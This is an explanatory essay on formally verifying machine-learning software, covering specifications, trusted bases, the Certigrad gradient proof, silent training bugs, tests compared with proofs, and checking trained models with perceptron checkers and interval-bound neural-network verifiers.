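# Formal verification of machine-learning software: whether to concentrate on it, and which properties to prove

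## What formal verification is and what it can be applied to in machine learning

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a computer program does what a written specification requires. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) traces the first systematic methods to Robert Floyd, Tony Hoare and Peter Naur in the late 1960s, although Alan Turing had similar ideas about twenty years earlier. Those early proofs were done by hand on tiny programs. Today software checks the proofs, and a few industries where failure is expensive rely on the method. Aircraft makers use an automatic analyser called Astrée to show that flight-control code of up to a few million lines contains no run-time errors such as invalid memory accesses.

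Most software still ships without any such guarantee. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes verified software as a narrow set of high-stakes components: operating-system kernels, compilers, cryptography and authorization systems. That set is growing. In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that its model Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

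### Specifications, proofs and the trusted base

A specification is a precise mathematical statement of what a program or model must do, and writing one is harder than it looks. Suppose a program has to sort a list of numbers, and the specification requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that specification. The specification must also require that each number occur in the output exactly as often as in the input. *ProofStudio* (Nagashima, 2026), a paper on a teaching tool for formal proof, uses this example and distinguishes verification from validation. A computer can verify that a statement follows from its assumptions, but a person still has to validate the statement by judging whether it captures what people wanted.

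A test runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones, so a thousand tests of a sorting program cover at most a thousand lists. A proof works from the text of the program and can cover every list at once. For example, if inserting a number into a sorted list always leaves the list sorted, then a program that builds its output by such insertions sorts lists of any length. In his lecture *The Humble Programmer* (1972), Edsger Dijkstra said that testing can be very effective at showing that bugs are present but is "hopelessly inadequate for showing their absence". He wanted programmers to develop the proof and the program together, with the requirements of the proof guiding how they write the program, because proving a program correct after finishing it would only add to their burden.

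A formal proof is written so that a computer can check every step. People, and increasingly AI systems, write such proofs in a proof assistant, software such as Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq) that uses one language for programs, theorems and formal proofs. By Rice's theorem, a classical result of computability theory, no tool can decide for every program whether it is correct, so proof assistants rely on a user to supply the ideas the machine cannot find. Checking a proof is easier than finding one, and a small program called the kernel does it by comparing each step with the axioms and rules of the logic. Because the kernel rejects an invalid proof wherever it came from, nobody has to trust the elaborate machinery that helps to construct proofs, as Avigad, Ganor and colleagues (2026) explain in *Formal verification of the S-two AIR*, a report on verifying part of a blockchain system in Lean.

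Something always remains to be trusted, however. The trusted base is everything that must be correct for a proof to hold but is not itself proved. It includes the kernel, and it includes the axioms that users add. A careless axiom can be ruinous. The rule that x/x = 1 seems harmless, but without the condition that x is not zero it yields

0 = 0 × 1 = 0 × (0/0) = (0 × 0)/0 = 0/0 = 1,

and from 0 = 1 anything at all follows, including the correctness of a broken program. Definitions need the same care. If the function named "mul" in a library does not in fact multiply, as Avigad and colleagues observe, then a flawless proof that mul x y equals mul y x establishes nothing about multiplication.

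The size of the trusted base is partly a choice. The blockchain team modelled in Lean the parts of the code where subtle errors seemed most likely. They left out the general machinery that gathers those parts together and stated its correctness as an explicit assumption in the theorem. Similarly, Anthropic's proofs show that 239 entry points (places where other programs call into the libraries) do not crash, under explicit assumptions about execution and limits on input size. Nagashima notes that Anthropic itself acknowledges that the guarantee is limited by the adequacy of its specifications and its mathematical model of the machine.

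### A worked example: the derivative of softplus

Machine-learning software contains an unusual amount of mathematics to prove things about. A typical learning program starts with a function that has adjustable numbers, called parameters. It measures how badly the function does on a set of examples, which is called the loss. It then computes the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as each parameter changes, and shifts the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Repeating these steps is called training. If the gradient is wrong, the error affects every later step.

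Selsam, Liang and Dill (2017), in *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics*, show on a very small case how a proof assistant exposes such a mistake. The case is softplus, the function log(1 + e^x), which neural networks use as a smooth version of "keep positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero". The task is to write a program f that computes its derivative. The specification is one line:

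for every real number x, f(x) equals the derivative of log(1 + e^x) at x.

Suppose the programmer first writes f(x) = 1/(1 + e^x), which is an easy mistake to make. The derivative of log u is 1/u times the derivative of u, and the programmer has left out the derivative of u.

The programmer now tries to prove in Lean that f meets the specification. At each moment Lean displays the goal, the statement that still needs a proof, and the programmer enters commands that transform it. One command unfolds the specification, another fixes an arbitrary x, and a third replaces f and softplus by their definitions. A fourth applies the known rules for differentiating logarithms, exponentials and sums. The goal that remains is

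1/(1 + e^x) = e^x/(1 + e^x).

Multiplying both sides by 1 + e^x reduces this to 1 = e^x, which is true only at x = 0. The theorem is about every x, so no proof exists. But the programmer can use the failed equation to find the error, since the left side is what the program computes and the right side is what it should compute. The programmer changes f to e^x/(1 + e^x) and runs the same commands again, and this time the proof succeeds.

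At x = 2 the first attempt gives 0.119 and the corrected function gives 0.881, so a single test at that point would have caught the error. A test at x = 0 would have missed it, because both functions give exactly 0.5 there. The error might also go unnoticed in use. Both functions are positive everywhere, so a program minimising softplus with the wrong derivative would still move downhill, and it wouldn't crash. At x = 2 its steps would be less than a seventh of the proper size, so the loss would fall more slowly than it should.

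For a function this small, a decent set of tests would work as well as a proof, and the example is not evidence about large systems. It does show how trying to prove the theorem leads to both the faulty expression and its replacement. The theorem is limited to real numbers with infinitely many digits, whereas the computer that runs f stores rounded ones. Selsam and colleagues treat rounding as a separate kind of error that other methods can address.

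### Three objects a theorem can be about

The softplus theorem is about learning code, the software that computes gradients, updates parameters, samples or infers. Training with that code produces a trained model, a function with fixed parameters. The model usually works inside a larger system, such as an aircraft or a hospital's diagnostic service, alongside sensors, ordinary programs and people. One can prove theorems about any of the three, but people who say "verified machine learning" do not always make clear which they mean.

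Theorems about learning code tend to be general. Selsam and colleagues went on to build Certigrad, a complete learning system with a proof that its random estimates of the gradient are correct on average. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) presents a Lean framework for neural networks that includes a theorem about backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients by working backwards through a network. The theorem shows that backpropagation returns the correct derivative for any network in the supported class, provided that the derivative supplied for each elementary operation is correct. Such a result holds for any training data, so it puts no limit on how badly the trained model may perform.

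Theorems about a trained model are specific to one set of parameters. The most familiar is local robustness, the property that a classifier's answer stays the same for all inputs within a set distance of a given input. In symbols, for a classifier f, an input x₀ and a distance ε,

f(x) = f(x₀) for every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε.

If x₀ is a photograph and the distance is the largest change to any one pixel, the theorem covers every alteration that changes no pixel by more than ε. Whether the property holds depends only on the trained parameters, so a model trained with a faulty gradient can still satisfy it, and a correct gradient doesn't guarantee it. Retraining the model ends the guarantee. Urban and Miné surveyed the field in 2021 and found that the large majority of formal methods for machine learning dealt with trained neural networks. They called training and data preparation "critical but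 often neglected".

A specification for the larger system sets requirements on what happens in the physical world. For an aircraft collision-avoidance system, it might require that two aircraft never come within a certain distance of each other. Proving this requires a mathematical description of how aircraft fly and how pilots respond to warnings, along with a property of the trained model that the proof can use. Conventional flight software offers a precedent for combining proofs so that one step establishes what another assumes. Engineers who prove facts about single functions in C may assume that memory accesses are valid, because Astrée establishes this for the whole program. The compiler CompCert, which its developers proved correct in Rocq, then guarantees that the machine code behaves as the source code does, provided the source is free of undefined behaviour, a condition that Astrée's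 analysis also covers.

A guarantee proved for one of these objects can fail to hold for another. Engineers often export a trained model to another format before they analyse it, and the exported version may differ from the one that runs, for example in how it fills in the pixels beyond the edge of an image. George and colleagues point out that a robustness certificate for the wrong convention is still valid, but for a computation that nobody intended.

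### One disappointing result, several possible causes

An implementation error is a difference between what the code computes and what its designers meant it to compute. Some of these errors stop the program or trigger a warning. Silent errors give wrong results without doing either, as the wrong softplus derivative would. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes silent errors in large language model training at Amazon, where the run carries on and the loss keeps falling. A falling loss is evidence that the model is fitting the examples it receives, but not that the data pipeline delivered the right examples or that the program saved and reloaded the parameters intact. There is also no general way to detect silent errors automatically because, according to *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026), what counts as a correct output depends on the function,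 its inputs and the context of the call.

A learning program can also perform poorly when its code is correct, for example because of label noise or a misspecified model. Label noise means that some training examples have wrong or random recorded answers. A statistical model is misspecified when its family of distributions does not contain the one that produced the data, as when someone fits a straight line to a curve. A small regression shows how similar the symptoms of different causes can be.

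Suppose a program fits a line y = wx + b by gradient descent, starting from w = 0 and b = 0, to data whose inputs are −3, −1, 1 and 3, each equally common. The measure of accuracy is the mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between the line and the recorded answers. In the first case, label noise, the true rule is y = x, but at each input half of the recorded answers are too high by 1 and half are too low by 1. In the second, a misspecified model, the answers are exact but follow the curve y = x + (x² − 5)/4. In the third, an implementation error, the answers follow the line y = x + 1 exactly, but the programmer forgot to include the update for b, so b stays at zero.

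| Cause | Recorded answers at −3, −1, 1, 3 | Line the program returns | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label noise | −3 ± 1, −1 ± 1, 1 ± 1, 3 ± 1 | y = x | 1 |
| Misspecified model | −2, −2, 0, 4 | y = x | 1 |
| Implementation error | −2, 0, 2, 4 | y = x | 1 |

In every case the loss at slope w is 1 + 5(1 − w)², so the losses match at every step of training as they fall from 6 to 1. But the remedies differ. Updating b brings the error in the last case to zero, and adding an x² term does the same for the curved data. With label noise, the program has already found the true rule, and all the remaining error is in the recorded answers.

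With four inputs, anyone who plots the data will quickly see the difference. A model with billions of parameters can't be plotted this way. Selsam and colleagues also add unfavourable loss surfaces, inadequate search and numerical instability to noise and poor model choice as rival explanations. They report that developers often assume one of these causes by default, so implementation errors can survive indefinitely.

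Suppose the specification for the regression program required it to return the line with the smallest mean squared error. An attempt to prove this would fail for the program that never updates b. It would succeed for the correct program, but that program's error would still be 1 in the noisy and curved cases. Researchers who agree on all of this still disagree about where to direct proof effort and which property to prove. The effort could go into the learning code, where a bug can be mistaken for bad data, into the trained model, whose behaviour users see, or somewhere else. The property could be a correct gradient, an answer that holds steady near a given input, a bound on how far accuracy on a sample can differ from accuracy on new data, or something closer to what the people who rely on the system need.

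## The case for verifying the learning software

One answer is to begin with the learning code. Aiken (2015), in *Verifying Deep Mathematical Properties of AI Systems*, gave a general argument for it. Alex Aiken, a computer scientist at Stanford University, was proposing to write programs that reason with probabilities and to prove them correct. According to the Future of Life Institute's grant page of the same name, the institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, recommended an award of $100,813. The same page explains why the argument is so general. Nobody can easily foresee what risks AI systems will pose, but some features of their software are easier to predict:

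1. AI systems will involve substantial software complexity.
2. They will depend on advanced mathematics, both in the code and in the arguments for why the code should work.
3. They will be flexible, and will seem to degrade gracefully under many implementation errors.

Aiken concluded that such systems are "all but impossible to verify empirically". A complicated program has many places for a silent error, and a developer who doesn't fully understand the mathematics is unlikely to find one by reading the code. The rival explanations that Selsam and colleagues list supply a premise about diagnosis:

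4. Other common problems, from noisy data to numerical instability, produce the symptoms of a bug, and developers blame them first.

These premises are about why testing is difficult. To make proof the remedy, the argument also needs something to prove, and both groups rely on this:

5. Learning algorithms already come with mathematical statements of what they should compute.

### Why learning programs tolerate mistakes

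People who build learning systems had noticed the graceful degradation well before Aiken's proposal. In a 2003 paper on recognising handwriting, *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis*, Simard, Steinkraus and Platt warned that incorrect implementations sometimes give reasonable results because learning algorithms "tend to be robust even to bugs". Grosse and Duvenaud explain in *Testing MCMC code* (2014) that a learning algorithm has to cope with noise in its data, so it can often compensate for the noise that a mathematical mistake introduces. A program with such a mistake may work on the small data set its developers try first and then fail completely on a larger or noisier one.

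Kuhn, a programmer whose models moved large sums of money, describes the resulting confusion in *Avoiding bugs in machine learning code*. If a classifier scores 0.58 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5, and the programmer expected 0.63, the method may suit the data badly, or a fault in the data pipeline may be feeding it the wrong features. Kuhn worried especially about boosting, which combines many weak classifiers into a strong one. The combination still works when a formula is slightly wrong, because the error only makes the weak classifiers a little weaker.

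How easily people notice errors depends on the task. In supervised learning, where a program learns from examples with recorded answers, people can often spot silly predictions. *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo* (2015) contrasts this with programs that estimate a marginal likelihood, the probability that a model as a whole assigns to the data. Such a program returns a single number, and nobody can tell by looking at the number whether it is far off.

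The mathematical statements in the fifth premise are easy to find, because researchers usually derive a learning algorithm on paper before anyone programs it. Aiken planned to verify four standard algorithms for reasoning with probabilities, and noted that each has a "very different notion of correctness". For example, the junction tree algorithm must return exact probabilities, while Gibbs sampling makes random draws whose distribution only has to approach the right one in the long run. Each notion involves a different area of mathematics, so each proof needs its own groundwork.

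*Verification of ML Systems via Reparameterization* (Tristan, Tassarotti and colleagues, 2020) gives another reason for connecting the mathematics with the code. Researchers have designed many provably robust or fair learning algorithms, but a bug in the implementation can make such a guarantee meaningless. The statements on paper may also need work before a computer can check them. Tristan and colleagues used Lean to formalise a textbook theorem that a program can learn decision stumps (classifiers that compare one number with a threshold) from enough examples. They found errors and many missing details in several published accounts of the theorem.

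### A sign error in one dimension

Selsam and colleagues illustrate the argument with a formula that a programmer works out by hand. In one dimension the quantity is

∫ N(x; μ, σ²) log N(x; 0, 1) dx,

where N(x; μ, σ²) is the height at x of a Gaussian, or bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. In words, draw x from the first curve, take the logarithm of the height of the standard curve at x, and average over all such draws. A program could estimate this by sampling, but a closed formula is faster. Since log N(x; 0, 1) = −½(x² + log 2π), and the average of x² is σ² + μ², the formula is

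−½(σ² + μ² + log 2π).

Kingma and Welling derived the same result for vectors in an appendix to *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013). The programmer in the example mistakenly writes −μ² where the formula has +μ². With σ = 1, the two versions compare as follows, where the slope is the rate at which each value changes with μ.

| μ | Correct value | Faulty value | Correct slope | Faulty slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
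| 0.1 | −1.42 | −1.41 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | −1.92 | −0.92 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | −3.42 | 0.58 | −2 | 2 |

The two values always differ by μ², which is 4 at μ = 2 but only 0.01 at μ = 0.1. Their slopes have opposite signs except at μ = 0. A program that maximises this quantity should move μ towards zero, but the faulty one moves it away, even where the two values agree to within one per cent.

In the story that Selsam and colleagues tell, the first experiment merely gives disappointing plots. The programmer rules out many other explanations before looking closely at this procedure, then writes a simple sampling estimate, compares the two on a few random inputs and finds a systematic difference. The number of samples needed to detect the difference depends on the inputs. At μ = 2, a single sample has a standard deviation of about 2.1, so with five samples the difference is four times the standard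 error of their average. At μ = 0.1, reaching the same ratio takes about 82,000 samples.

Easier checks exist. The standard bell curve is never higher than 0.399, and the logarithm of 0.399 is −0.92, so the average logarithm of its height cannot be 0.58. At μ = 0.1, where this argument doesn't help, numerical integration would give the true value to many digits without random sampling. A programmer who suspects this procedure can therefore check it in minutes. In the story, coming to suspect it is what takes time, because the data, the model and the optimization could also be at fault.

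Selsam and colleagues ask whether it would be easier if the computer checked the algebra, or did the algebra itself with a guarantee that it was correct. Shahin (2026), in *Automatic Certified Differentiation in Lean*, built a command that gives this guarantee for derivatives of functions of one variable. Given f(x) = log(3/x), the command applies the rule for logarithms and then the rule for quotients, collecting the condition x ≠ 0 as it goes. It returns a derivative equal to −1/x, together with that condition and a formal proof. The rules are theorems in Mathlib, a large community library of mathematics in Lean. The command differentiated all 500 randomly generated functions that Shahin tried, with a median time of 0.18 seconds.

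### What Certigrad's theorem states

Selsam and colleagues built Certigrad to show that the method extends from a single formula to a system that trains models. Certigrad trains models that make random choices, and it represents them as stochastic computation graphs, which come from Schulman, Heess and colleagues' *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2015). Such a graph is a set of nodes joined by arrows that never form a loop. Input nodes hold data and parameters. A deterministic node computes a function of the nodes that point to it, and a stochastic node draws a random value from a distribution that depends on those nodes. In Certigrad, the leaf nodes, which have no arrows leading out of them, are the costs. The loss is the sum of the costs, averaged over the random draws.

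One example is a simple variational autoencoder, a model that encodes an image as a few random numbers and reconstructs the image from them. The graph multiplies an image x by parameters W₁ and applies softplus. A stochastic node then draws z from a Gaussian centred on the result. Further nodes multiply z by parameters W₂, squash the product into the range from 0 to 1, and compare this reconstruction with x. The loss is

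L(W₁, W₂) = E[cost(x, sigmoid(W₂z))], with z drawn from N(softplus(W₁x), I),

where E means the average over draws of z, and I says that the components of z vary independently, each with variance 1.

The random draw is an obstacle for ordinary backpropagation because W₁ affects the loss only by changing which values of z are likely. For example, suppose x is drawn from a Gaussian with mean θ and standard deviation 1, and the loss is x². The average loss is θ² + 1, so the true gradient is 2θ. A program that treats the drawn x as a fixed number returns 0, because x² then doesn't depend on θ.

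Schulman and colleagues describe two correct ways to estimate the gradient from a draw. The score-function estimate multiplies the cost by the derivative of the log probability of the draw, which here gives x²(x − θ). The pathwise estimate writes x as θ + z, where z comes from a standard Gaussian, and differentiates the cost with z held fixed, which gives 2(θ + z). Both are unbiased, since each averages exactly 2θ, but the pathwise estimate is more useful here because it is less noisy. At θ = 1, where the true gradient is 2, single estimates have a standard deviation of about 5.5 with the score function and 2 with the pathwise method.

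For a whole graph, Schulman and colleagues proved on paper that the two kinds of estimate combine:

∇E[sum of costs] = E[Σ_w Q_w ∇log p(w) + Σ_c ∇c].

The first sum is over the stochastic nodes w that the parameter reaches without passing through another stochastic node, and Q_w is the total of the costs that w influences. The second sum is over the costs c that the parameter reaches through deterministic nodes alone.

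Certigrad's theorem makes the corresponding statement about a program. Write g for a graph, θ for its parameters, X for the random values at its nodes, and bprop for the procedure that computes gradients. The theorem is

E[bprop(g, θ, X)] = ∇E[cost(g, X)].

The procedure may return a different gradient each time it runs, but the average over its random draws equals the true gradient of the loss. This holds for every graph that users can assemble from Certigrad's building blocks, provided that four preconditions hold:

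- The graph is well formed (WellFormed). For instance, each node has its own identifier and each leaf holds a single number.
- The necessary gradients exist (GradsExist). Certain nodes, which the structure of the graph determines, must be differentiable whatever values the random draws take.
- The averages exist (IntegralsExist), meaning that every function the theorem integrates has an integral.
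- The gradient of each average equals the average of the gradients (CanDiffUnderInts), so that a proof may move the gradient inside the integral.

Moving a gradient inside an average is not always valid. For example, if x = θ + z as before, but the cost is now 1 when x is positive and 0 otherwise, then the average cost is the probability that x is positive. At θ = 0, this probability rises at a rate of about 0.40 per unit of θ. But the cost of any single draw is flat on both sides of the jump, so the pathwise derivative is 0 wherever it exists, and its average is also 0. Certigrad's theorem doesn't apply to the pathwise calculation here, because the cost has no derivative at the jump.

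A user who wants the guarantee for a particular model must prove that the model meets the preconditions. Some of these are undecidable in general, but Selsam and colleagues expect most models to satisfy them for simple reasons. They wrote a program that searches for such proofs, and it found one for a variational autoencoder.

Differentiability may be a more common obstacle than they suggest. *Smoothness Analysis for Probabilistic Programs with Application to Optimised Variational Inference* (2022) examined 14 example programs in Pyro, a language for probabilistic models. Their probability densities were often non-differentiable in many parameters. But Schulman and colleagues note that the pathwise formula requires only a continuous function with a derivative almost everywhere, so a function with a corner, such as the one that replaces negative numbers with zero, can fail a strict differentiability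 condition and still have correct pathwise gradients.

The theorem is about averages, but a running program draws individual samples, so Certigrad connects the two by giving every random program two meanings. In proofs, the program is a rule that takes any function and returns its average value over the program's outputs. When run, it takes a pseudo-random number generator and returns a sample. Each way of building a random program has matching definitions for the two meanings. For the Gaussian and other basic distributions, Certigrad assumes that the sampling procedure matches the density.

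### How failed proof steps guided the code

Selsam and colleagues began the proof immediately after drafting the specification, before they had a program. They started with a placeholder for bprop that always returned zero. The proof failed, and they used each failure to decide what to write next. When the proof seemed to need induction over some data structure, they made the program recurse over that structure. When a goal required one branch of the program to return a value with a particular average, they worked backwards to find such a value.

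The same process corrected the specification. The first version had no preconditions, and the attempt to prove it showed that it was false without a well-formed graph and the necessary gradients. To get started quickly, Selsam and colleagues had also assumed simplified rules of calculus that left out conditions on integrability, knowing that these rules were unsound. When they later replaced them with sound ones, they had to add the two preconditions about integrals to the theorem, but the code didn't change.

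The resulting program was simple but slow. It computed the gradient for one parameter at a time and repeated work that it could have reused. Selsam and colleagues then wrote a faster version that handles many parameters together and uses memoization, storing intermediate results so that it computes each only once. This time they wrote the code first and then tried to prove that it always gives the same answer as the slow version. The memoizing code was short but still contained two implementation errors, one conceptual and one syntactic. The failed proof exposed both and showed how to fix them.

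These two errors are the paper's most direct evidence for the method. The slow version served as a reference implementation, and the proof compared it with the fast version on every graph. Running both versions on a few sample graphs might have revealed the same errors, so this is evidence that proving finds errors, but not that testing would have missed them.

### Verified optimizations and a training run

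Developers of learning systems often begin with a model that is easy to understand but gives very noisy gradient estimates, then derive by hand another model with the same loss and better estimates. An algebra mistake in the derivation changes what the system learns. Certigrad includes two such transformations, with proofs that they preserve the loss, so a user can write the simple model and let Certigrad derive the other.

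The first transformation replaces part of the loss with a closed formula. In a variational autoencoder, the loss includes a KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, between the encoder's Gaussian and a standard one. In one dimension it equals

½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²).

Half of μ² appears here for the same reason as in the formula with the sign error, and a programmer deriving this expression by hand could make the same mistake. Selsam and colleagues' one proof that the replacement is correct covers every model that uses it.

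The second transformation changes how the graph samples from a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The graph instead draws from the standard Gaussian, multiplies the result by σ and adds μ. The random draw no longer depends on any parameters, so the program can use pathwise estimates. In the x² example, this change cuts the standard deviation of the estimate from 5.5 to 2. The theorem about bprop would hold for either version, since it concerns only the estimate's average. Applying both transformations to a naive variational autoencoder gives the gradient estimate that Kingma and Welling proposed.

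Selsam and colleagues used Certigrad to train this model, with two layers each in the encoder and decoder, on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. They also trained it with the same optimization procedure in TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library, and ran both systems on two processor cores. The losses fell at the same rate, and Certigrad took 7% longer for each pass through the data. The proof adds no running time, because the computer checks it only during development. Most of the work in training is matrix multiplication, which Certigrad passes to Eigen, an optimised library that the proof does not cover. As with softplus, the theorem does not account for rounding.

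The experiment shows that a system with a proof can run at a practical speed, at least for a small model. It doesn't show that the proof improved the results, because TensorFlow had no such proof and trained the model equally well. Any errors in TensorFlow made no visible difference here, so a benefit from verification would have to appear in other models or in the time developers spend looking for faults.

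Later work proves the same kind of theorem for components of newer networks. In *Verified Deep Learning with Lean 4*, Koonce proves from three axioms that the gradient of each supported operation is its exact derivative. The operations include convolution, which image-recognition networks use, and self-attention, which is central to language models.

### From hidden errors to proof

Certigrad makes it credible that people can prove learning code correct. Whether hidden errors are a good reason to do so is a separate question. Graceful degradation and the habit of blaming the data or the model are strong reasons to distrust a system's overall loss or accuracy as a sign of correct code. But a test can also examine one component on inputs the tester chooses, so that noisy data and a poor model don't obscure the result.

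Simard and colleagues, who described this tolerance for bugs before Aiken did, recommended this kind of test. Their program made small changes to the inputs and parameters of a network module, measured how the output changed, and compared the result with what the gradient code returned. If a large module failed, they tested its parts until they found the faulty one. They report that this simple, automated procedure saved considerable debugging time.

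Grosse and Duvenaud worked on harder programs to test. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) explores the possible explanations of some data by taking random steps, so there is no single correct output to compare with. Their solution was to test the formulas separately from the random steps. At each step the program draws a new value for one quantity x from its distribution given the other quantities z. The programmer has derived that distribution by hand from the model's joint distribution, and for any two values x and x′ the two must satisfy

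p(x′ | z) / p(x | z) = p(x′, z) / p(x, z).

The test picks random values and checks the equation to about ten decimal places. It needs no averaging, so statistical noise cannot mask an error. To try it out, Grosse and Duvenaud changed a 0.5 in their code to 0.51. The change would make one estimated variance about 2% too large, and they observe that a developer looking only at predictions might never notice. The test for that formula failed at once, and the tests for the other formulas passed.

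Another check, the Geweke test, covers the whole program. It alternates between updating the parameters from the data and generating new data from the parameters. If the program is correct, the parameters keep the distribution that the model specifies. With the 0.51 error, the variance grows by about 2% each round until it explodes. The test amplifies a small error that ordinary use would hide, but it doesn't show where the error is.

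*Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo* reports that exact checks caught the vast majority of the bugs found in its code, and that the Geweke test and comparisons on small problems with known answers caught a handful more. These checks found bugs in a kind of program whose output the paper describes as hard to judge by eye. The fifth premise therefore supports testing as well as proof, because the mathematics that provides a theorem to prove also provides equations to check.

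Proofs can catch errors that tests miss. Almost any random input will expose a wrong sign or constant, but some errors depend on the structure of the computation. For example, a program might reuse a stored result incorrectly only when two branches of a graph meet in a certain way, and random tests may never produce such a graph. Certigrad's theorem covers every well-formed graph that meets the other preconditions. A failed proof also tends to point to the faulty expression, as it did for softplus, whereas after a failed Geweke test the programmer has to keep reading the code. Nor can programmers tell from the number of bugs that tests found how many remain. Grosse and Duvenaud write that they naturally "have no idea" about the mistakes they haven't caught.

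Tristan and colleagues argue for proof on different grounds: in adversarial or safety-critical settings, no amount of testing may be enough. An attacker can search for the one input that the tests missed, so even a rare error matters. This argument doesn't depend on noise hiding errors. It supports verification where someone has a motive to look for errors, but it would apply equally to software that doesn't learn, such as a web browser or a payment system, so it isn't a reason to favor learning software.

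Hidden errors justify proof in particular only if enough of them slip past exact tests and lie in code that the theorem covers. A bug in WebPPL, another language for probabilistic models, shows why the location matters. *Measuring the reliability of MCMC inference with bidirectional Monte Carlo* (2016) describes two procedures that should, with high probability, give estimates below and above the true value of a quantity. In one experiment with WebPPL, the estimates that should have been too high came out well below the ones that should have been too low. The researchers traced the contradiction to a subtle error in how WebPPL drew samples from a multivariate Gaussian. This statistical check found an error that a theorem like Certigrad's would not have ruled out, because Certigrad assumes that its Gaussian sampler is correct.

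Selsam and colleagues cite one case as evidence that errors persist in real learning software. Theano, a library for building neural networks, had been in development for almost a decade when someone reported a model whose loss diverged in the middle of training. The symptom was obvious, but the developers needed experiments and comparisons with other systems before they agreed that an implementation error was the most likely cause. This fits the premise that people suspect other causes before they suspect the implementation. However, nobody had found the error or worked out which models it affected by the time the paper was published in 2017, so the case can't show whether a proof about the gradient code would have prevented it.

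## The case for verifying the trained model instead

When the Theano error was discovered, nobody knew which models it had damaged. A developer who can prove a safety property of each finished model has less need to know, because the proof holds whether or not the training code was correct. Airline passengers and hospital patients depend on the function that training produced, so a guarantee for them has to be about that function.

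Correct code can still produce a dangerous model. In *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*, a 2019 post from the AI company DeepMind, Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues define a bug as any behaviour inconsistent with the specification, which covers what a trained model does as well as what its code does. One of their examples is an image classifier that recognises a photograph of a sloth with more than 99% confidence. After a change of at most 0.0078 to each pixel, it is more than 99% confident that the photograph shows a race car. Training with correct gradients can produce such a classifier, because training lowers the average loss on the examples without limiting the worst case. Kohli and colleagues also describe software agents that matched people on average at finding a goal in mazes but failed completely on some surprisingly simple mazes.

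### Checking an answer instead of the program that found it

Faulty code can also produce a good model, and checking the model is often easier than verifying the code. *Verified Perceptron Convergence Theorem* (Murphy, Gray and Stewart, 2017) provides an example of both. A perceptron sorts examples into two classes by the sign of a weighted sum of their measurements, w·x + w₀. The training program adjusts the weights whenever they misclassify an example. It stops after a full pass through the examples without a mistake, and the final weights form a separator between the two classes.

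Murphy and colleagues wrote a perceptron in the proof assistant Rocq, then called Coq, and proved that it finds a separator whenever one exists. They also built a hybrid, in which an unverified C++ program looks for the separator and a short Coq program checks the result in one pass over the examples. They proved that if the checker finds no misclassified example, the weights separate the data. Errors in the C++ program could therefore keep it from ever finishing, but the checker would reject any wrong separator it produced. The trusted base still includes the translation of the checker into Haskell, the language in which it runs.

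One of their tests used 208 sonar echoes from rocks and metal cylinders, with 60 measurements each. Training took 275,227 passes through the data, while checking the trained model takes only one.

| Program | Time on the sonar data |
|---|---|
| Coq perceptron, optimised | 2.14 hours |
| C++ perceptron with exact fractions | 6.56 hours |
| C++ perceptron with rounded numbers | 49 seconds |
| Coq check of a separator | 0.3 seconds |

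The separator from the fast C++ program misclassified two of the 208 echoes because of rounding errors. The same program returned a valid separator for another data set, which contains measurements of 150 iris flowers. Nobody could prove the program correct, because it makes errors, but a check lasting a fraction of a second is enough to prove that the iris separator is valid.

However, rejecting a bad separator doesn't produce a good one. The 49-second run on the sonar data didn't find a separator that passes the check, and on random data sets of 50 examples, the fast program typically misclassified about 60% of the examples. A user who needs a perfect separator has to use exact arithmetic, and the verified program was three times as fast as the C++ one when both used it.

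Checking the result would also catch the forgotten update in the earlier regression example. A line has the smallest mean squared error exactly when its errors average zero and the products of errors and inputs also average zero. For the program that never updates b, every error is 1, so the check fails. With the noisy or curved data, both averages are zero, so the check correctly passes. This works because the squared error of a line has a single lowest point. The loss of a neural network usually has many low points, so a zero gradient doesn't show that training has found the best parameters, and no comparably simple test shows whether a correct program would have returned this network. People who check trained networks therefore check how the network behaves.

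### How a neural-network verifier works

The perceptron checker goes through a finite list of examples. A question about a network's behaviour usually covers far too many inputs to try one by one. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, put it in a general form. Given a network f, a region X of possible inputs and a condition ψ on the output, is it true that

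ψ(f(x)) holds for every x in X?

A verifier searches for a counterexample, an input x in X whose output breaks the condition. If it shows that none exists, it has proved the property. Unlike a proof assistant, it needs no human help. Urban and Miné look at the tools aircraft makers use and conclude that safety-critical work needs methods that are automatic and sound, meaning that they never declare a false property true.

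Local robustness is a question of this kind about the inputs near a given x₀. A classifier computes a score for each class and answers with the class that scores highest, so if c is the right class for x₀, the property is

f_c(x) − f_j(x) > 0 for every other class j and every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε.

The simplest method is interval bound propagation. It starts with the lowest and highest value of each input and works out limits for every neuron, layer by layer. If a layer computes y = Wx + b and its inputs lie between l and u, then its outputs lie between

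W⁺l + W⁻u + b and W⁺u + W⁻l + b,

where W⁺ keeps only the positive weights and W⁻ only the negative ones. Many networks then apply ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, which turns the limits l and u into max(l, 0) and max(u, 0). If the limits on the final scores are good enough to guarantee the condition, the property holds. The method is sound but incomplete, meaning that it may fail to prove a true property.

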